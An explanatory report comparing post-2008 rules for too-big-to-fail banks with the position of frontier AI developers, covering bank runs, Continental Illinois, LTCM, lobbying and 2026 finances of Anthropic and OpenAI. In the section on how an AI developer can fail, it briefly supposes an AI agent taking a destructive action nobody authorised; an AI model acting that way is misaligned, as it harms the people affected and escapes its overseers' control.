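# Too-big-to-fail banks and the post-2008 rules for systemically important firms as a precedent for AI developers

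## What "too big to fail" means and what was built after 2008

People call a firm "too big to fail" when its collapse would do so much damage that they expect the government to rescue it. The phrase caught on in the United States in 1984, after Congressman Stewart McKinney used it at a hearing about government support for Continental Illinois, a failing bank. It became a household term in the financial crisis of 2008, when several governments spent public money to keep large banks from failing. Ben Bernanke (2010), who chaired the US central bank (the Federal Reserve) during the crisis, told the commission that investigated it that a firm's complexity, ties to other firms and critical functions matter as well as its size. His test was whether the firm's unexpected liquidation would severely hurt the financial system and the economy.

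After the 2008 financial crisis, governments wrote special rules for too-big-to-fail banks. The rules are stricter for banks whose failure would do more damage to everyone else, which makes them a possible model for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The rules are hard to understand without knowing how a bank fails.

### How a bank breaks

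A bank borrows money that its lenders can take back at short notice and lends it out for years. Here is an invented bank, in billions of dollars:

| What the bank owns | | Where the money came from | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | 10 | Deposits, repayable on demand | 60 |
| Loans, repayable over many years | 90 | Short-term borrowing from investors and other banks | 32 |
| | | Capital (shareholders' money) | 8 |
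| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

The Nobel Prize's *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (2022) describes a model, published by the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig in 1983, of how banks serve both savers and borrowers. Savers want to be able to withdraw their money at any time, while people who buy houses or build factories need to know that the lender won't suddenly demand repayment. Because savers rarely all need their cash on the same day, a bank can pool their deposits, keep a little cash and lend out the rest.

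Capital is a source of funding, like deposits, so it is misleading to say that a bank "holds" capital as if it were money in a vault, as Farag, Harland and Nixon point out in *Bank capital and liquidity*. Unlike deposits, capital never has to be paid back while the bank stays in business, so it can absorb losses. If borrowers default on 5 of the 90, the loans shrink to 85, capital shrinks to 3, and the depositors are still safe. If borrowers default on 9, the bank owns 91 and owes 92, and it is insolvent. Banks expect some defaults every year and charge enough interest to cover them, so capital is there for unexpected losses.

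A bank can also fail when its loans are good. Suppose a rumour leads depositors and investors to demand 50 at once. The bank pays out its 10 in cash and has to sell loans to raise the other 40. Buyers can see that it is in a hurry and offer 80 cents on the dollar, so it has to sell loans worth 50. The loss of 10 is more than its capital of 8, so it now owns 40 and owes 42. The shortfall falls on the depositors and investors who waited, because those who ran were paid in full.

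It can be sensible to join a run even if you think the rumour behind it is false, as long as you expect other people to run. Bernanke testified that few firms can stay solvent if they must sell their assets at fire-sale prices, so the fear of a run can partly cause the failure that people feared.

Runs also spread. Some of the 32 in the table came from other banks, which take the loss out of their own capital if this bank collapses. Depositors elsewhere may suspect that their bank made the same sort of loans or lent to the failed bank, and Farag and colleagues identify both suspicions as ways one failure can cause others. Fire sales spread losses too. Each forced sale lowers the price of similar assets, lenders respond by demanding more collateral from everyone who owns them, and those firms then have to sell as well.

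In August 2007, investors grew nervous about US subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit). They had been buying asset-backed commercial paper, a kind of short-term IOU, from vehicles that owned bundles of loans. The amount of this paper outstanding fell by almost $200 billion in a month. According to Bernanke, lenders pulled back even from vehicles that probably had no exposure to subprime. He judged that the prospective mortgage losses were too small relative to global markets to explain the crisis that followed. Most of the damage came from the way the financial system amplified those losses.

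Governments have long insured ordinary savers' deposits to prevent bank runs, because insured depositors have no reason to rush to withdraw their money. But the lenders who pulled their money out in 2007 and 2008 were largely professional investors without such insurance.

A bank's failure hurts more than its bankers because other firms can't quickly take its place. A bank spends years getting to know its borrowers, and most of that knowledge is lost when it fails. Bernanke's research on the 1930s, which the Nobel Prize account summarises, found that bank failures turned an ordinary recession into a long depression for this reason. After 2008 the UK went through its deepest recession in 80 years, according to the Bank of England's *What is capital?*, and a million more people were out of work.

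### Four terms

*Systemic importance* is the degree to which a firm's failure would damage the wider system, regardless of how likely the firm is to fail. A very cautious bank can therefore be more systemically important than a reckless small one. Regulators adopted the wording in *Policy Measures to Address Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2011), published by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. It defines these institutions as firms whose disorderly failure would cause significant disruption because of their size, complexity and interconnectedness.

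Regulators who judge firms one at a time can miss the risks that firms create together. Most of the investment vehicles that investors fled in 2007 were small, but collectively they were a threat. Bernanke said that if a regulator had tried to restrict them, the banks behind them could have replied, correctly, that no single vehicle threatened anyone.

An *implicit guarantee* is the unwritten expectation of rescue, which lets a firm borrow more cheaply. The standard American example is Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two nominally private companies that guaranteed and repackaged mortgages. Lenders assumed that the federal government would rescue them, and the resulting lower borrowing costs helped them dominate several lines of business.

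*Moral hazard* is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. With large banks, it works mainly through their lenders. Lenders who expect a rescue don't charge much extra interest when the bank takes more risk, and they don't monitor it closely, so the bank loses one of its main reasons to be careful.

*Forbearance* is a regulator's choice not to act against a firm although it has grounds to. Bernanke conceded something close to this when he said that US bank regulators had, in some cases, known about weak risk systems at large institutions and hadn't pressed hard enough for repairs. The admission carries some weight because he was talking partly about the Federal Reserve, but it doesn't establish why the regulators held back. Forbearance is a too-big-to-fail problem only if the regulator fears that weakening a large firm would harm the economy, and not if it has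 simply misjudged the risk.

### What governments built

The main dates are these:

- 2008: Governments rescue several large financial firms. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, gets no rescue and goes bankrupt in September, which makes the crisis much worse.
- 2009: The Federal Reserve runs a stress test on the largest US banks.
- 2010: The United States enacts the Dodd-Frank Act, which among much else creates the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a council of regulators that can bring financial firms other than banks under stricter supervision.
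- November 2011: The Financial Stability Board publishes its first list of global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, with 29 names on it.
- July 2012: Nine large banks file the first living wills with US regulators. Two more follow in October, as FDIC (2012) slides record (the FDIC is the agency that insures American deposits).
- 2016 to 2019: National authorities phase in the extra capital that a place on the G-SIB list brings with it.

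Four of those tools matter most for the rest of this report. *Designation* is an official decision that a named firm is systemically important, which makes it subject to the stricter rules. A *capital surcharge* requires a designated bank to fund more of itself with shareholders' money, so that it can lose more before it fails. A *living will*, or resolution plan, is meant to let the authorities wind a bank down without a public rescue. A *stress test* estimates whether a bank's capital would last through a specified disaster.

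The surcharge initially ranged from 1% to 2.5% of *risk-weighted assets*, a total that counts each asset in proportion to its estimated risk. If regulators counted the invented bank's cash at zero and its loans at two-thirds of their value, the bank would have 60 in risk-weighted assets, and a 2.5% surcharge would be 1.5. That would raise its capital from 8 to 9.5, which still wouldn't have been enough to survive the run above, which cost it 10.

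National authorities apply these rules because the Financial Stability Board can't impose them itself. In the United States, the Federal Reserve sets the surcharge. The list is still in use. Gandel (2026) reported in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* that it again has 29 banks and that JPMorgan is the only one with a buffer as high as 2.5%. According to the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Publishes 2025 G-SIB List* (2025), banks on the list are also subject to requirements for debt that can absorb losses if they fail, regular checks on whether the authorities could wind them down, and higher expectations of their risk management.

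Surcharges and stress tests are meant to make bank failures rarer. Living wills have the job of making a failure tolerable when it happens, which is in one respect harder and more important. Bernanke thought nobody would believe a government that tried to end the implicit guarantee by announcing it would never rescue a bank again, because few governments will accept a devastated economy when a rescue costs less, and even if one administration held firm, investors would bet on the next one giving in. The promise becomes believable only once the government could tolerate the bank's failure. That was not the case in 2008, when no US authority had the legal power to wind down a failing bank holding company in an orderly way. When the first living wills came out, the Associated Press (2012) reported that the government had entered the crisis without a plan for doing so.

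### Three ways an AI developer can fail

Frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train models at great expense and then sell access to them. People use the models through a chat window, and other businesses connect their own software to them. "Too big to fail" could mean three different things for these companies.

The company could go bankrupt. Its shareholders and lenders would lose money, as would suppliers that had built data centres because of its contracts. But another firm could buy the model and keep it running unchanged, and customers might notice little beyond the change of owner.

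An AI developer's service could stop because of a technical fault, a cyberattack, a court order or the developer's own decision to withdraw a model, even while the company had billions in the bank. Customers would bear the loss, and those with no replacement ready would lose the most.

An AI developer's product could also cause harm. A criminal might use a model to break into a hospital's computers, or an AI agent might take a destructive action that nobody authorised. This could happen while the developer is solvent and its service is running normally, and the people harmed might never have been its customers.

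Bank rules deal mainly with the first of these. Capital exists to absorb financial losses, and a US living will must set out a strategy for "rapid and orderly resolution under the Bankruptcy Code" (Federal Reserve 2012). These rules also cover much of the second case, because a bank that can't pay its debts can't make its customers' payments either. Harm from the product itself mostly falls under other rules. Bernanke treated abusive subprime lending as a failure of consumer protection, although he also counted such failures among the triggers of the crisis.

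With an AI developer, the three events can happen separately, and their remedies can conflict. The public would want a bankrupt developer's model to keep running while a court sorts out the debts, but would want a dangerous model switched off, possibly within hours. More capital would help a developer survive losses or pay compensation, but it wouldn't restore an interrupted service or make a model safer. Once hospitals and government agencies depend on a model, switching it off would also cause an outage, so a regulator with good grounds to order a shutdown would have a strong reason to hesitate.

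AI developers also have no close counterpart to a bank run. They take no deposits, and their shareholders can't demand their money back whenever they like. If trouble at one developer spreads to others, it will have to do so in some other way, perhaps through a shared supplier or a flaw that several models have in common.

A regulator who wanted to borrow the bank model would therefore have to check each part of it first, and the rest of this report follows the order in which a regulator would do that. It starts with whether size really did hold bank supervisors back, and whether AI developers have reached a similar position. It then covers the choice of firms, the surcharge, the plans for failure and shutdown, the stress tests and the examiners who work inside the firms. It ends with the political questions of whether a legislature will pass such rules before a disaster and how anyone could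 tell afterwards that they had worked.

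## How size and interconnection held regulators back from large banks

### Fear of starting a run

Continental Illinois, the Chicago bank whose rescue popularised the phrase "too big to fail", was in visible trouble for two years before its crisis in 1984. In the mid-1970s it had set out to become one of the country's largest business lenders, and by 1981 it was the largest. As it grew, it bought $1 billion of loans from Penn Square, a small Oklahoma bank that lent recklessly to oil and gas explorers. When Penn Square failed in July 1982, it became obvious that Continental had checked the loans badly.

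Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker and C. T. Conover, the Comptroller of the Currency, whose office supervised the bank, then asked Continental's directors for changes. The FDIC's *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"* describes this request, drawing on a later book by the journalist William Greider. The directors refused. William Isaac, then chairman of the FDIC, remembered them replying that this would be the end of the bank and that the regulators would be to blame. The regulators could have issued a formal order but chose not to. Isaac said it took "real gumption" to accept responsibility for one of the biggest banks in the world when nobody knew what would happen.

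The directors' threat was credible because Continental borrowed mostly from large investors who could withdraw their money within days. It had few ordinary savers because Illinois law banned branches. If the investors had learned that a regulator was forcing out the management, many would have withdrawn their money, and the order could have caused the failure it was meant to prevent. A regulator runs the same risk with a small bank, but that bank's failure would do much less damage.

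The run came anyway, in May 1984, after rumours that the bank was going bankrupt. The bank lost about 30 percent of its funding in ten days, according to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*. A $4.5 billion loan package from 16 other banks didn't stop the run. The FDIC then promised to protect all of Continental's depositors and general creditors, although insurance covered only the first $100,000 of a deposit. The promise calmed lenders for a couple of months, and when withdrawals resumed, the FDIC took 80 percent ownership of the bank. Shareholders lost their investments, the top managers lost their jobs, and the FDIC eventually lost about $1.1 billion.

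Officials defended the rescue by pointing to the almost 2,300 smaller banks that had money in Continental. The FDIC counted 66 that had more money there than their total capital. Congressional staff objected that this overstated the danger because it ignored deposit insurance and what a liquidator would have recovered. Isaac answered that the small banks would still have lost more than $1 billion and that some would have failed. Later research on other banks' share prices found only weak evidence that investors had expected the trouble to spread.

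Continental only partly supports the idea that size protects a bank from its supervisors. Regulators do seem to have held back in 1982 because they feared the consequences, but the Federal Reserve's general counsel thought the damage was already done by then. Regulators could have slowed the bank more safely in the 1970s, but they held back because it was successful, which would have protected a fast-growing small bank too. Charles Partee, a Federal Reserve governor, said that getting tough with banks that were making good money was "just not going to be acceptable".

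### Why lenders don't believe a promise not to rescue

Suppose a large bank's collapse would cost the country 100 and a rescue would cost 30. The government wants lenders to be careful, so it announces that it will never rescue the bank. If the bank then gets into trouble, the government has to choose between losing 100 and losing 30, and it pays the 30. Lenders can predict this, so they ignore the announcement and charge the bank less interest than the risk warrants, and the moral hazard remains.

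The government might still refuse to rescue the bank, to frighten lenders to other banks. But refusing costs an extra 70 today, so it makes sense only if it prevents more than 70 of losses later. A later government would get most of that benefit, while the present one would take the blame for the collapse.

The lenders' side takes a little more arithmetic. Say they think the bank has a 1 percent chance of failing in any year and that they would lose half their money if it did. They then need an extra half a percentage point of interest to cover the expected loss. If they are certain of a rescue, they can do without it. On $1 trillion of debt, a half-point discount saves the bank $5 billion a year. The government doesn't pay out this subsidy in cash. It gives the bank free insurance. (Estimates of the real discount vary widely.)

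In September 1984 Conover nearly said publicly that some banks had this insurance. He told Congress that regulators had no way to handle the failure of one of the country's largest banks as they would a small bank's. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by the R Street Institute, reported that the government wouldn't let any of the 11 largest banks fail.

*Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects* (O'Hara and Shaw, 1990) measured investors' reaction with an event study, which compares a share's movement around an announcement with the movement expected given the wider market. Shares in the banks that investors thought were covered did better than expected, and shares in banks left out did worse. A guarantee for lenders can help shareholders because cheaper borrowing raises profits. The size of the effect varied with a bank's solvency and size. Investors reacted to the policy that the Journal's report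 suggested, not the one Conover had intended, so a belief in rescue can raise a bank's share price even when it rests on a newspaper's reading of an official's remarks. Because the study measured share prices around a single announcement, it can't show how much less the banks went on to pay for their debt.

Regulators tried to undo the belief that large banks would be rescued. Gerald Corrigan, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, proposed "constructive ambiguity", which meant keeping every bank and its depositors unsure whether they would be protected. But in the example above, lenders who think a rescue is only 80 percent likely still give the bank a discount of 0.4 percentage points, or $4 billion a year. William Seidman, Isaac's successor at the FDIC, wrote that the markets always knew which banks were too big to fail.

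In 1991 Congress passed a law, FDICIA, that required the FDIC to use the cheapest method of dealing with a failed bank, even if uninsured depositors lost money. The law allowed an exception for systemic risk if two-thirds majorities at both the FDIC and the Federal Reserve supported it. The Treasury secretary then had to approve it after consulting the president. This procedure made a rescue harder to authorise, but it did not reduce the harm that a large bank's failure could do to other banks. The Minneapolis Fed's *Fixing FDICIA* argued in 1998 that the exception was too broad.

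Gary Stern, the Minneapolis Fed's president, and his colleague Ron Feldman developed the argument in their 2004 book *Too Big to Fail*. They thought officials rescued creditors mainly for fear that losses would spread, and that creditors would keep expecting rescues as long as officials had that fear. Their main remedy was to make a large failure less damaging, for example by rehearsing one in advance and making payment systems more robust. They wanted to reduce the damage until refusing a rescue would cost less than paying for one.

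### Entanglement through contracts

The failure of a firm that is neither a bank nor especially large can still frighten officials. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy people and institutions. It had $4.8 billion of its investors' money at the start of 1998, and that August it held more than $125 billion in assets, mostly bought with borrowed money. It had over 60,000 trades, many of them in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a bond or a share index.

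The fund had bet broadly that markets would become calmer. In August 1998 Russia devalued its currency and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors worldwide rushed to safer assets, and LTCM lost $1.8 billion that month. By late September it was days from default.

*Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, describes what could have happened if the fund had defaulted. About 75 firms had lent to it against government securities, and about 50 had derivatives contracts with it. Most held collateral, and they could have cancelled their contracts and sold that collateral at once, because US law exempts such contracts from the freeze that normally protects a bankrupt firm. The exemption limits each trading partner's losses, and the Working Group thought it made markets safer overall. But dozens of firms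 would have been selling and replacing similar positions at the same moment, in markets with few buyers left. LTCM estimated that its 17 largest trading partners would lose between $3 billion and $5 billion in total.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York invited the main creditors of Long-Term Capital Management to its offices and encouraged them to find the least disruptive solution. Fourteen firms put in $3.6 billion and took 90 percent of the fund. The intervention was much milder than the rescue of Continental Illinois, since no public money went in and the original owners lost most of what they had. But it showed that a central bank would step in over a firm it had no duty to supervise if that firm was closely tied to others.

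No supervisor had been limiting LTCM's borrowing, so its case can't show that interconnection made supervisors timid. The fund's lenders were supposed to limit its borrowing, but each saw only its own dealings with the fund. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, concluded in *Long-Term Capital Management* that regulators had also looked too narrowly, watching individual firms and industries but failing to examine the links between them.

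### Political influence

Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, from 1996 to 1999. Early in 1998 she considered asking the public whether to change the rules for derivatives that firms traded privately, outside any exchange. According to *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*, by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favours stricter rules, Lawrence Summers, then a senior Treasury official, called her to object. He reportedly said that he had 13 bankers in his office who predicted the worst financial crisis since the Second World War if she went ahead. She raised the question four months before LTCM's crisis and met fierce opposition. Writing after the 2008 financial crisis, Born (2013) blamed decades of deregulation for the system's fragility.

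She published her questions in May. In October, weeks after the LTCM rescue, Congress temporarily barred her agency from acting on them, and in 2000 it exempted most of these contracts from regulation.

Like the Continental directors, the bankers warned that regulators would cause the disaster by acting. The warning had some basis, because the legal status of private derivatives was uncertain. If they had turned out to be unlawful futures contracts, whoever was losing on one might have refused to pay. But Robert Rubin, the Treasury secretary at the time, later gave a more political explanation. He told the commission that investigated the financial crisis that he had agreed with Born's views but found the industry's opposition insurmountable. His account is convenient, because he had publicly opposed her in May 1998.

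The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $164 million on lobbying from 1999 to 2008. After accounting scandals at both, the House passed a bill in 2005 to create a stronger regulator. A Senate committee approved a tougher bill, but the full Senate never voted on it. Congress created the regulator in July 2008, less than six weeks before the government had to take over both companies.

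Lobbyists also put pressure on regulators through members of Congress. Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that when word of a proposed rule got out, lobbyists complained to the members who oversaw his agency, and those members would then "harass" it.

The best statistical evidence comes from *A Fistful of Dollars* (2011), in which the International Monetary Fund economists Igan, Mishra and Tressel matched lobbying reports with records covering around 90 percent of US mortgage lending. Between 2000 and 2007, lenders that lobbied harder on mortgage and securities rules made bigger loans relative to borrowers' incomes, expanded their lending faster, and had faster growth in the share of loans they sold to investors. In areas where these lenders had expanded fastest,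 more borrowers were behind on their payments in 2008. Lobbying lenders were also more likely to receive bailout money.

To check whether the lobbying itself mattered, Igan and colleagues tested whether lobbying on unrelated financial issues showed the same pattern. They also used the distance from a lender's headquarters to Washington as a stand-in for the cost of lobbying, since distance shouldn't directly affect how carefully a firm lends. The results held up, but they still declined to call the link causal, because lenders with risky businesses may have more reason to lobby. They also report that 93 percent of the bills to tighten regulation between 1999 and 2006 never became law, which is weak evidence of lobbying's influence because most bills of every kind fail in Congress.

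The study also sorts lenders by how much they lobbied, not by how much damage their failure would do. It describes the political spending of Ameriquest, a subprime lender that gave at least $20.5 million to political groups and still shut down in 2007 without a rescue. A firm can therefore buy influence without being too big to fail. But a very large firm has more money to spend, and it can also credibly threaten that its failure would damage the wider financial system, which Ameriquest couldn't.

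### Dependence on what the firm knows about itself

An examiner at a small bank can read a large share of the loan files. At Continental, the Comptroller's office read a sample and relied on the bank's own controls to catch problems in the rest. Congressional staff later pointed out that those controls were bad, so the sampling was least reliable at the kind of bank that needed checking.

By 2008, size and interconnection had become a greater obstacle for regulators. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to explain the crisis, reported in 2011 that a month before Lehman Brothers collapsed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still asking what exposures Lehman's derivatives contracts had created. Senior managers at AIG, a giant insurer, did not know the terms and risks of their own company's derivatives on mortgage securities. The commission called Citigroup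 "too big to manage"; the bank's chief executive had paid little attention to its mortgage securities.

Relying on a firm for information about its finances also makes regulators more vulnerable to the other pressures that hold them back. A regulator who can't check the firm's books independently will struggle to dispute its lawyers' and bankers' predictions of disaster. When the regulator doesn't know who owes what to whom, a rescue looks like the safer choice.

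### What lenders learned in 2008

Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five big American investment banks, ran out of willing lenders in March 2008. The Federal Reserve lent about $29 billion against its mortgage assets so that JPMorgan would buy it, and Bear's lenders got their money back. On 7 September the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and protected their lenders too.

Eight days later Lehman, which was larger than Bear, went bankrupt. Anyone who had lent to it expecting a rescue was wrong. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, which had insured banks against losses on mortgage securities. If AIG had failed, the banks would have had to bear those losses themselves. Later that month regulators closed Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, and let its bondholders take losses. Within days they used the 1991 law's systemic-risk exception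 for the first time, to support a takeover of another large bank, Wachovia. On 29 September the House voted down a $700 billion rescue fund, and share prices plunged. Congress approved the fund four days later.

People still disagree about why the government didn't rescue Lehman. Bernanke has maintained that Lehman lacked the collateral for the Fed to lend to it legally. The economist Laurence Ball argued in a 2018 book that it had enough, and that officials were reacting to political anger over earlier bailouts. The commission thought the inconsistency of rescuing other firms but not Lehman increased the panic.

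The example of the 100 and the 30 fits the overall pattern but not every decision. Officials don't know either number when they choose, and they may have underestimated the first for Lehman. After they saw the effects of Lehman's collapse, they and Congress paid for rescues on a scale that would have been politically impossible a month earlier.

### Poor judgement and missing powers

None of this proves that supervisors went easy on large banks before the crisis because of their size. A government can miss a danger for ordinary reasons and then find that the firm in danger is too big to let fail.

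The commission's findings partly support this view. It rejected the claim that regulators had lacked power. The SEC could have made the investment banks hold more capital, and the New York Fed and other regulators could have restrained Citigroup. The commission attributed their inaction in part to the political pressure described above, but it also put great weight on a widespread faith that markets would correct themselves and firms would police themselves. That faith would lead to lax supervision of firms of every size. The commission's prime example was the Federal Reserve's failure to set prudent mortgage-lending standards, which would have covered small lenders as well as large ones.

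Four of the ten members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission dissented. Three of them, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, pointed out that banks had also failed in countries with different regulators and different politics, which makes it hard to treat American lobbying as the main cause. Regulators also lacked the legal power to wind down a bank holding company, and no one had clear authority over borrowing by the hedge fund LTCM.

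At Continental, supervisors probably let the risks build up because the bank looked successful, and were then afraid to correct the mistake because the bank was so large. If that is the usual pattern, size mostly explains why supervisors hesitate after finding problems, rather than why they miss them. The clearest evidence of such hesitation would be a case in which officials knew the facts, had the legal power to act, and gave the bank's importance as a reason for holding back.

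### HSBC and the threat of prosecution

In December 2012 HSBC, one of the world's largest banks, admitted that failures in its controls had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million through it. It paid $1.9 billion and reached a deferred prosecution agreement with the US Justice Department, under which prosecutors filed charges but would drop them if the bank met the agreement's terms for five years. If convicted, HSBC could have lost its licence to operate in the United States. A 2016 report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee found that the department's own money-laundering section had recommended prosecution, and that Britain's finance minister had warned American officials about the effect on financial stability.

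In March 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder told a senator he was concerned that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because of warnings that a criminal charge would hurt the national economy and perhaps the world's. Two months later he told a House committee that people had misconstrued the remark, that no bank was too big to jail, and that the Justice Department would bring any case it could prove.

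The two statements are less contradictory than they sound, because a prosecutor can be willing to charge a large bank and still give weight to the damage a charge would cause. Holder never said that size alone had decided the HSBC case. But a prosecutor who weighs the damage will treat a large bank more gently than a small one for the same offence. In 2014 Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to crimes in the United States. Prosecutors had talked to bank regulators beforehand about letting the banks keep their licences, and both stayed open.

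## Judging whether AI developers have reached the same position

Someone who calls an AI developer too big to fail may mean that the government would rescue the company if it ran out of money, that the economy would suffer if its models stopped working, or that regulators already treat it leniently because they fear the consequences of doing otherwise. All three are usually true of a very large bank. Only one or two might be true of an AI developer, so each claim needs its own evidence.

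### What a developer earns and owes

The clearest public account of a frontier developer's finances is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that the maker of the Claude models filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that an updated version put revenue for the first nine months of the year at $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier.

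Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from a change in the value of notes it had issued, not from spending. Investors can swap the notes for shares, so the notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) gives the operating loss for the half-year as $693 million and the second quarter's operating profit as nearly $1 billion.

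Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at a price that valued the company at about $2 trillion. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that it raised more than $107 billion in total, including $26 billion that a group of chip and cloud companies invested privately.

Market value is a poor guide to the damage a failure would do, because it measures what shareholders could lose. Officials feared AIG's collapse because of what it owed others. Anthropic's largest obligations are its promises to buy computing power, and estimates vary. An October 2026 essay in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, cited reports of at least $518 billion over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cited a New York Times tally of up to $807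 billion, which includes agreements whose cost depends on conditions such as how much capacity the suppliers deliver. The Korea Times put the figure at nearly $900 billion.

If the figure is $800 billion and the payments fall evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe $80 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter was running at a little under $70 billion a year, so it would have to keep growing to pay for what it has ordered. It isn't close to running out of money, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion on hand before the listing.

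Anthropic's computing contracts make it vulnerable to a weak version of a bank run. The contracts last for years, while many customers pay only for what they use and could leave next month. If many of them left, the company would still owe money for unused chips. But customers don't have a depositor's reason to rush, because a customer who expects everyone else to switch can safely stay until the service gets worse.

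Trouble would probably come more slowly at an AI developer than at a bank, as investors declined to put in more money. Borrowing could speed it up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNBC that he hopes the company will earn an investment-grade credit rating and that he would like to use debt at some point. If a developer relied heavily on short-term loans, its lenders could run much as Continental's did.

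### Who else would lose money

Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors. Amazon and Google have invested in the company. They and Microsoft also sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. Nvidia, AMD and other chip companies joined the private share sale in November. If Anthropic failed, many of these firms would lose both an investment and a customer.

Such arrangements also make it hard to tell how healthy the industry is. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer and the developer spends it on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker's sales rise by $10 billion, although nobody outside the two companies has bought anything. Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, wrote in the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) that this "circular financing" makes underlying demand hard to gauge.

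There is no agreed total for the industry's obligations. Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* reports an ECB estimate that the big technology companies had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at the end of June, well above the debts on their balance sheets. The Next Web's *Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big to fail’* put Big Tech's AI spending commitments at nearly $2.4 trillion in August. For most of the large cloud companies, investment in AI infrastructure exceeded operating cash flow this year, and they have sold more than $200 billion of bonds in the United States alone.

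Banks seem to have lent little of this directly, at least in Europe. UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area* reports that by June, euro area banks had committed €24.3 billion to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain, of which €11 billion had not yet been used. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that the ECB considers the banks well placed to absorb a shock but is more worried about investment funds and other non-banks, where safeguards are less developed.

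Losses at those funds could still reach the banks, because the funds provide a significant share of the banks' funding. As a warning, the ECB cited a US hedge fund that had recently collapsed after investing borrowed money in AI, according to TechCentral.ie's *ECB fears AI bubble and draws comparison with dotcom crash*. The fund resembles LTCM more closely than any AI developer does.

Nearly all of these figures describe the industry as a whole and give little indication of what would happen if a single developer failed. In August 2026, Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, was careful to ask whether AI was becoming another *sector* that was too big to fail. A sector can be too big to fail even if no company in it is, just as the investment vehicles of 2007 were dangerous only together. The rules for G-SIBs wouldn't cover such a sector, because they designate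 individual firms.

### Whether the government would rescue a developer

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested in an interview with the Wall Street Journal that the federal government might provide a "backstop" if the company's finances faltered. Sam Altman, the chief executive, withdrew the suggestion within days, but by then the White House AI adviser David Sacks had already ruled out a bailout.

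Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI benefits more from looking too big to fail than it would from an actual rescue. Investors are more willing to fund a risky data centre if they expect the government to support the tenant. Politicians are slower to withdraw support from an industry if they expect a stock market crash to follow. On this view, Friar's remark was a mistake because it forced the White House to deny something that had been more useful to OpenAI when left unsaid.

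Leicht doubts that the government would rescue an AI developer. He argues that governments save large firms for their jobs or their strategic value, as the US did with its carmakers in 2008–09 and the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971. The carmakers employed many people in Michigan, a politically important state, whereas OpenAI employs few, mostly in California, which presidential candidates don't fight over. Strategic value is a better argument for rescuing OpenAI, but a crash would weaken it, because voters would ask why such a vital technology had missed its revenue targets.

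He also points out that other firms could reuse the data centres, while a car factory is expensive to convert. This is true of buildings and power connections but less so of chips. According to Realtid, the ECB noted that the industry's debts outlast the useful life of many of the chips they pay for. A data centre that stood idle through a long slump would therefore lose much of its value. Much of the planned spending hasn't happened yet, so a crash would cancel some projects before they were built, though this would still hurt the suppliers counting on those orders.

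Leicht's other reason is that AI is unpopular, so a bailout would be a liability for any president who approved it. The November 2026 midterm elections seem to support his view. The Korea Times says AI arguably contributed to a large Democratic victory in which scepticism about data centres played a part.

Leicht concedes that the distinction between one developer and the industry is the weak point. Sacks could say that the government cared about AI rather than OpenAI, but it is hard to see how OpenAI could collapse without bringing down much of the industry. Its partners would lose their contracts with it, and investors would probably lose confidence in its rivals too.

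On 29 October 2026, Greg Casar, Maxine Waters and 11 other House Democrats introduced a resolution that tries to rule out bailouts in advance. It demands that Congress "refuse to provide any additional funds or exceptional regulatory support" to companies that an AI crash makes insolvent, according to Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself*. Townhall (2026) reports that the resolution would also rule out emergency lending and capital injections.

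In the Senate, Adam Schiff (2026) said on 19 November that "No AI company is too big to fail". Townhall reported the following week that he planned to introduce a resolution after the Thanksgiving recess. The House resolution isn't binding, and Congress could repeal even a binding law in a crash.

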